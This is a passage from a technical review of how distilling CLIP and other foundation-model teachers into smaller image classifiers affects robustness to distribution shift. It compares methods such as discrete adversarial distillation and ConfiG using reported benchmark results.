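Distillation improves robustness most when the teacher was trained on very varied images and the student gets new training images that draw on the teacher's broader training. The teacher is usually CLIP, which was trained on web images and their captions. Students trained to imitate CLIP on ordinary photographs alone also gain robustness, but much less, and they can still fail on kinds of images missing from their own training data.

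### Distilling CLIP on perturbed images

Zhou and colleagues distilled a large version of CLIP into ImageNet classifiers. Their method, discrete adversarial distillation, makes extra training images from the ImageNet photographs:

1. It changes the pixels of a photograph slightly, in the direction that raises CLIP's loss on the correct label.
2. It passes the result through an image tokeniser. This network encodes the image as a grid of entries from a learned codebook and rebuilds the picture from them, so pixel noise should come out as a change in texture or shape.
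3. It keeps the new image only if CLIP still classifies it correctly.
4. The student trains on hard labels and CLIP's soft targets for the original photographs, and on CLIP's soft targets alone for the new images.

The distillation temperature is 4. Because the new images depend only on the teacher, the same set can be used throughout training, and the whole process takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. Standard adversarial training takes about 11 times as much as ordinary training because it generates new attacks on the student throughout.

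The table separates the effect of CLIP's soft targets from the effect of the new images. The student is ViT-B, a vision transformer. ImageNet-Rendition contains artworks and other depictions of objects, and ImageNet-A contains difficult photographs.

| Training of ViT-B | ImageNet | Rendition | Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, original photographs | 79.9% | 39.5% | 29.2% | 19.0% |
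| Distillation, original photographs | 78.6% | 51.5% | 34.7% | 16.0% |
| Hard labels, new images added | 80.2% | 51.7% | 36.9% | 24.6% |
| Distillation, new images added | 79.6% | 65.1% | 46.1% | 31.8% |
| CLIP teacher | 79.9% | 87.7% | 61.6% | 64.2% |

All four students have nearly the same ordinary accuracy, so almost all of the gain on shifted images is effective robustness. Zhou and colleagues call distillation on the original photographs both surprisingly effective and inadequate, and the results support both descriptions. This distillation added 12 points on renditions, but left the student 36 points behind CLIP and made it slightly worse on ImageNet-A. The full method closed about half the gap to CLIP on renditions and sketches and 28% of it on ImageNet-A.

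CLIP's soft targets helped more when the student also trained on the new images, adding 13.4 points on renditions, 9.2 on sketches and 7.2 on ImageNet-A. When the student trained on the original photographs alone, the soft targets added 12.0 points on renditions and 5.5 on sketches but lowered the ImageNet-A score by 3.0.

CLIP still influenced the hard-label student trained on new images, because its gradients shaped those images and its outputs determined which ones were kept. The perturbation was also essential. When Zhou and colleagues passed photographs through the tokeniser without perturbing them, the student reached 49.3% on renditions and 34.9% on sketches, about the same as with the original photographs. Adding images is therefore not enough if they contain little that is new to the student.

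The strongest earlier method in the comparison, Pyramid adversarial training, scored 47.7% on renditions and 36.8% on sketches. The full method scored 17.4 points higher on renditions and 9.3 points higher on sketches. The paper's introduction gives gains of 17.8 and 11.3 points over a different method, but attaches each figure to the wrong data set. A student first trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection of photographs, did better still, scoring 72.1% on renditions and 51.2% on sketches.

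### Changing only the teacher

Zhou and colleagues also distilled several teachers into a ResNet-34 using only the original photographs. The loss and the images stayed the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of the teacher. In the last column, lower mean corruption error (mCE) is better.

| Teacher | Teacher's training data | ImageNet | Rendition | Sketch | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
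| None | – | 66.5% | 32.4% | 21.0% | 94.5 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | ImageNet | 72.6% | 37.9% | 25.6% | 80.2 |
| Discrete ViT | ImageNet | 74.2% | 38.2% | 25.4% | 77.4 |
| ViT-B with discrete adversarial training | ImageNet | 74.3% | 37.8% | 25.4% | 77.1 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | Web images | 72.4% | 45.4% | 29.8% | 79.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L | Web images | 74.5% | 41.2% | 28.5% | 77.1 |

The three ImageNet teachers have different architectures and different defences against shift, but their students score within half a point of each other on renditions. Those students gained 5 to 6 points on renditions and 6 to 8 on ordinary photographs, so higher general accuracy probably explains most of the gain on renditions. The baseline also looks weak, since its 66.5% is lower than the 70.0% that Ojha and colleagues got from the smaller ResNet-18.

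CLIP's students scored another 3 to 8 points higher on renditions and 3 to 4 points higher on sketches, but their ordinary accuracy was no higher. This is good evidence that they gained something from CLIP in particular, although the teachers also differ in size, and Zhou and colleagues did not match how soft the teachers' outputs were.

On corrupted images CLIP had no advantage as a teacher. Students moved towards CLIP's own mean corruption error (mCE, where lower is better) of 60.2. Distillation on the original photographs lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 69.0 but raised ViT-B's from 54.5 to 61.5. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) similarly found that, among large models, CLIP did best on natural shifts, while Noisy Student, a form of distillation that adds noise while the student trains, did best on artificial ones.

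CLIP's strength on drawings comes largely from the drawings in its training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) labelled thousands of images by hand and trained classifiers to separate natural images from renditions, such as drawings. They applied these classifiers to LAION, a public collection of web images often used to train CLIP models. At least 7.9% of a deduplicated version, or 16 million images, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. A CLIP model trained only on LAION's natural images did noticeably worse on renditions.

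CLIP's training method contributes little to robustness by itself. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP models trained on ImageNet photographs with captions are not robust to the usual ImageNet shifts. A distilled student that improves on sketches may therefore be benefiting indirectly from sketches in the teacher's training data.

Zhang and colleagues had rejected this explanation in *Feature Contamination*. They cited earlier work by Mayilvahanan and others, in which CLIP stayed robust when trained without images that closely resembled the test images. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues later found that at least 6.4% of the pruned training set, or about 12 million images, were still renditions.

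If distillation helps because of the teacher's broad training, it should help less when the student has had similar training. *Generalizable Knowledge Distillation from Vision Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) supports this with an experiment on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. The students trained on street scenes from a video game and were tested on real streets. They learned to match the internal features of their teacher, DINOv2, which was trained on a large and varied image collection.

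Conventional distillation improved only one of two students that had the same architecture but different starting weights. Measured by the average overlap between predicted and true regions, the student that had trained only on ImageNet rose from 44.2 to 49.9 per cent, while the student that started as a smaller DINOv2 model fell from 58.8 to 58.2 per cent. The teacher scored 61.1 per cent.

### How much robustness survives

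CLIP's robustness does not transfer fully even to students with the same architecture. In *Feature Contamination*, such students closed only about half the gap in effective robustness. One ResNet student matched its teacher on ordinary photographs (76.3% against 76.2%) and nearly matched it on ImageNetV2, a second test set collected in the same way. But it trailed the teacher by 6.0 points on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions, by 13.0 on sketches and by 15.6 on renditions.

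The student's largest losses are mostly on images unlike any in its training data. But it also lost 15.0 points on ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs, so the lack of drawings in that data can't fully explain the losses.

Some students in that study did worse than their teachers on ordinary data. A vision transformer reached 73.6% on ImageNet, compared with 79.4% for its teacher, CLIP. A student trained on camera-trap photographs scored 32.3 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with its teacher's 49.3. For these two students, poor distillation in general may explain part of the lost robustness.

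The training schedule also matters. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, a small student trained without a teacher scored 37.2 on real streets, while the teacher scored 58.8. Training the student on the labels and the teacher's features together gave 46.4. Copying the features first and learning the labels afterwards gave 50.9, and adding an initial round of copying on ImageNet photographs raised this to 53.1. All three runs used the same loss for matching features. A more elaborate loss that lets the student draw on features from anywhere in the teacher's image added only one more point.

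Lv and colleagues blame a conflict between the two objectives. They think training on the labels pushes the student towards details of the video game, while matching the teacher's features pushes it towards something more general. The conflict may be real, but protecting the copied features from further change during label training added only 0.1 points. The separate copying stage also gave the student much more training, which could explain part of the gain.

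Their experiment with further street scenes changes only the student's inputs. Adding two more synthetic datasets improved the student's performance on real streets, even when the student used them only to copy the teacher and never saw their labels. A teacher can make unlabelled images useful, which helps when labels are expensive.

Better ways of imitating CLIP bring smaller gains. *CLIP-RD* (2026) trains the student to reproduce relations between examples as well as individual outputs, and improves on an earlier method by 1.1 to 2.0 points on shifted versions of ImageNet. Larger teachers don't reliably help. *When Better Teachers Don't Make Better Students* (2025) distilled five CLIP-type teachers into four small students and found that the larger teachers helped only marginally. Its tests were mainly questions about images and did not involve a deliberate distribution shift.

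### Generating images on which teacher and student disagree

Popp and colleagues studied distillation when whole groups of images are missing from the student's training data. In their face experiment, the task was to classify gender. Every woman in the training photographs was young and blond, and every man was old and not blond, but the test set contained every combination of age, hair colour and gender. A small student distilled from CLIP was 94.0% accurate overall but only 53.4% accurate on its worst group. The teacher was 91.9% accurate on its own worst group.

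Their remedy, ConfiG, deliberately begins with a flawed student. They distil an auxiliary student on the real photographs, so that it learns to rely on hair colour and age. A diffusion model, which can generate and edit images, then changes each photograph towards a different class, for instance by turning an old, dark-haired man into an old, dark-haired woman. Finally, ConfiG adjusts the edited image $\tilde x$ to lower

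$$p_y(\tilde x)^2 + \bigl(1 - p^t_y(\tilde x)\bigr)^2$$

where $y$ is the new class. If both networks give the new class 0.95, the loss is 0.905. If the teacher gives it 0.95 and the student 0.10, the loss is 0.0125. The method therefore looks for images that the teacher finds clear and the student gets wrong. On the finished face images, the auxiliary student agreed with the teacher only 20% of the time. A new student then trains on a mixture in which a generated image replaces a real one half the time.

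The theory behind ConfiG requires the generated images to be harder for the student than for the teacher. Popp and colleagues show how a gap in confidence produces this. Suppose the teacher gives its predicted class a probability of at least $a$, the student gives that class at most $b$, and the class is correct with probability at least $1-\eta$. If the logarithm of the ratio between the two networks' probabilities for any other class is at most $C$ in size, the student's risk exceeds the teacher's by at least

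$$(1-\eta)\log\frac{a}{b} - \eta C$$

With $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.05$ and $C = 3$, the difference is at least 1.9. Popp and colleagues concede that some constants in their main result are infeasible to estimate.

The next table compares two teachers, with and without generated images. The sports task is to recognise six activities in places that differ from those in the training photographs.

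| Test | Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student, real photographs only | Student, with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, worst group | Weaker | 75.7% | 38.4% | 67.7% |
| Faces, worst group | Stronger | 91.9% | 53.4% | 88.2% |
| Sports, all images | Weaker | 59.6% | 36.7% | 44.6% |
| Sports, all images | Stronger | 95.7% | 37.7% | 58.7% |

When trained only on real photographs, the student saw the same images with either teacher, so those results isolate the effect of the teacher. On sports, a teacher that was 36 points more accurate improved the student by one point. When the student also had generated images, that gain grew to 14 points. The teacher's knowledge of other places helped little until the student had images where that knowledge mattered. On faces, the stronger teacher helped with or without generated images.

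The bird experiment, which had misleading backgrounds, was harder. Generated images raised accuracy on the worst group from 13.0% to 39.5%, far below the teacher's 93.8%. Distillation without generated images did about as well, reaching 40.0%, when the training set was larger and 10% of its real photographs showed a bird over the opposite background.

Image alterations that take less compute can also rival the diffusion model. With only real photographs, aggressive cropping, flipping and mixup together reached 37.2% on the worst group of birds and 61.7% on sports, while ConfiG with mild cropping reached 39.5% and 58.7%. On faces, ConfiG was well ahead, at 88.2% against 74.4%. Combining generated images with stronger alterations usually worked best, which suggests that the two partly complement each other. Random cropping and flipping also improved a distilled student in the ShiftKD experiments.

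The search for disagreement matters more on some datasets than on others. On faces, changing the class of each photograph without that search already gave 87.0% accuracy on the worst group. On sports, the search raised accuracy from 44.1% to 58.7%. When training and test photographs of pets came from the same distribution, ConfiG did much worse than a rival method that generates many images with little compute each (50.9% against 71.0% with similar total compute). It caught up only when Popp and colleagues generated eight images per photograph.

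### Soft targets on the same images

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the new images need their own soft targets. They adapted adversarially robust distillation, the method of Goldblum and colleagues, to use the same new images and the same CLIP teacher, with CLIP's output for the original photograph as the target for each new image. The student reached 55.6% on renditions and 38.6% on sketches. A student trained on CLIP's output for the new image itself reached 65.1% and 46.1%, and one trained on hard labels reached 51.7% and 36.9%.

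Most of the benefit seems to come from learning CLIP's output for each altered image. If softness were all that mattered, CLIP's output for the original photograph should have worked nearly as well. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the full method also trains the student on CLIP's outputs for the original photographs.

Popp and colleagues also trained the same small student on hard labels, which allows a comparison with distillation when neither uses new images. On the worst group of faces, hard labels gave 57.8% and distillation 53.4%, a difference well within the variation between runs. On sports, hard labels gave 38.4% and distillation 37.7%. Soft targets from a very accurate teacher therefore gave no clear protection against either shift. This is only a weak test of regularisation, because CLIP was probably almost certain about these easy training photographs, and its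 soft targets would then have been nearly the same as hard labels. Adding ConfiG's images, labelled by the teacher, also improved hard-label training substantially.

None of these studies trained a label-smoothed student on the wider set of images, so the effect of smoothing itself remains unmeasured. But Lv and colleagues' students, like those in *Feature Contamination*, gained robustness from their teachers without any soft class probabilities.

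Some newer methods train the student to match the teacher's encoding of a text description instead of its encoding of the image. *All Centers Are at most a Few Tokens Apart* (2025) applies this idea to medical images from different hospitals, on the grounds that text encodings depend less on an image's source than image encodings do. A description such as "a picture of a dog" gives a photograph and a sketch the same target, much like the shared soft targets that Lee and colleagues used without a separate teacher. Hospitals are harder to handle than drawing styles because no ordinary phrase describes how one hospital's images look, so the method has to learn descriptions from the data.
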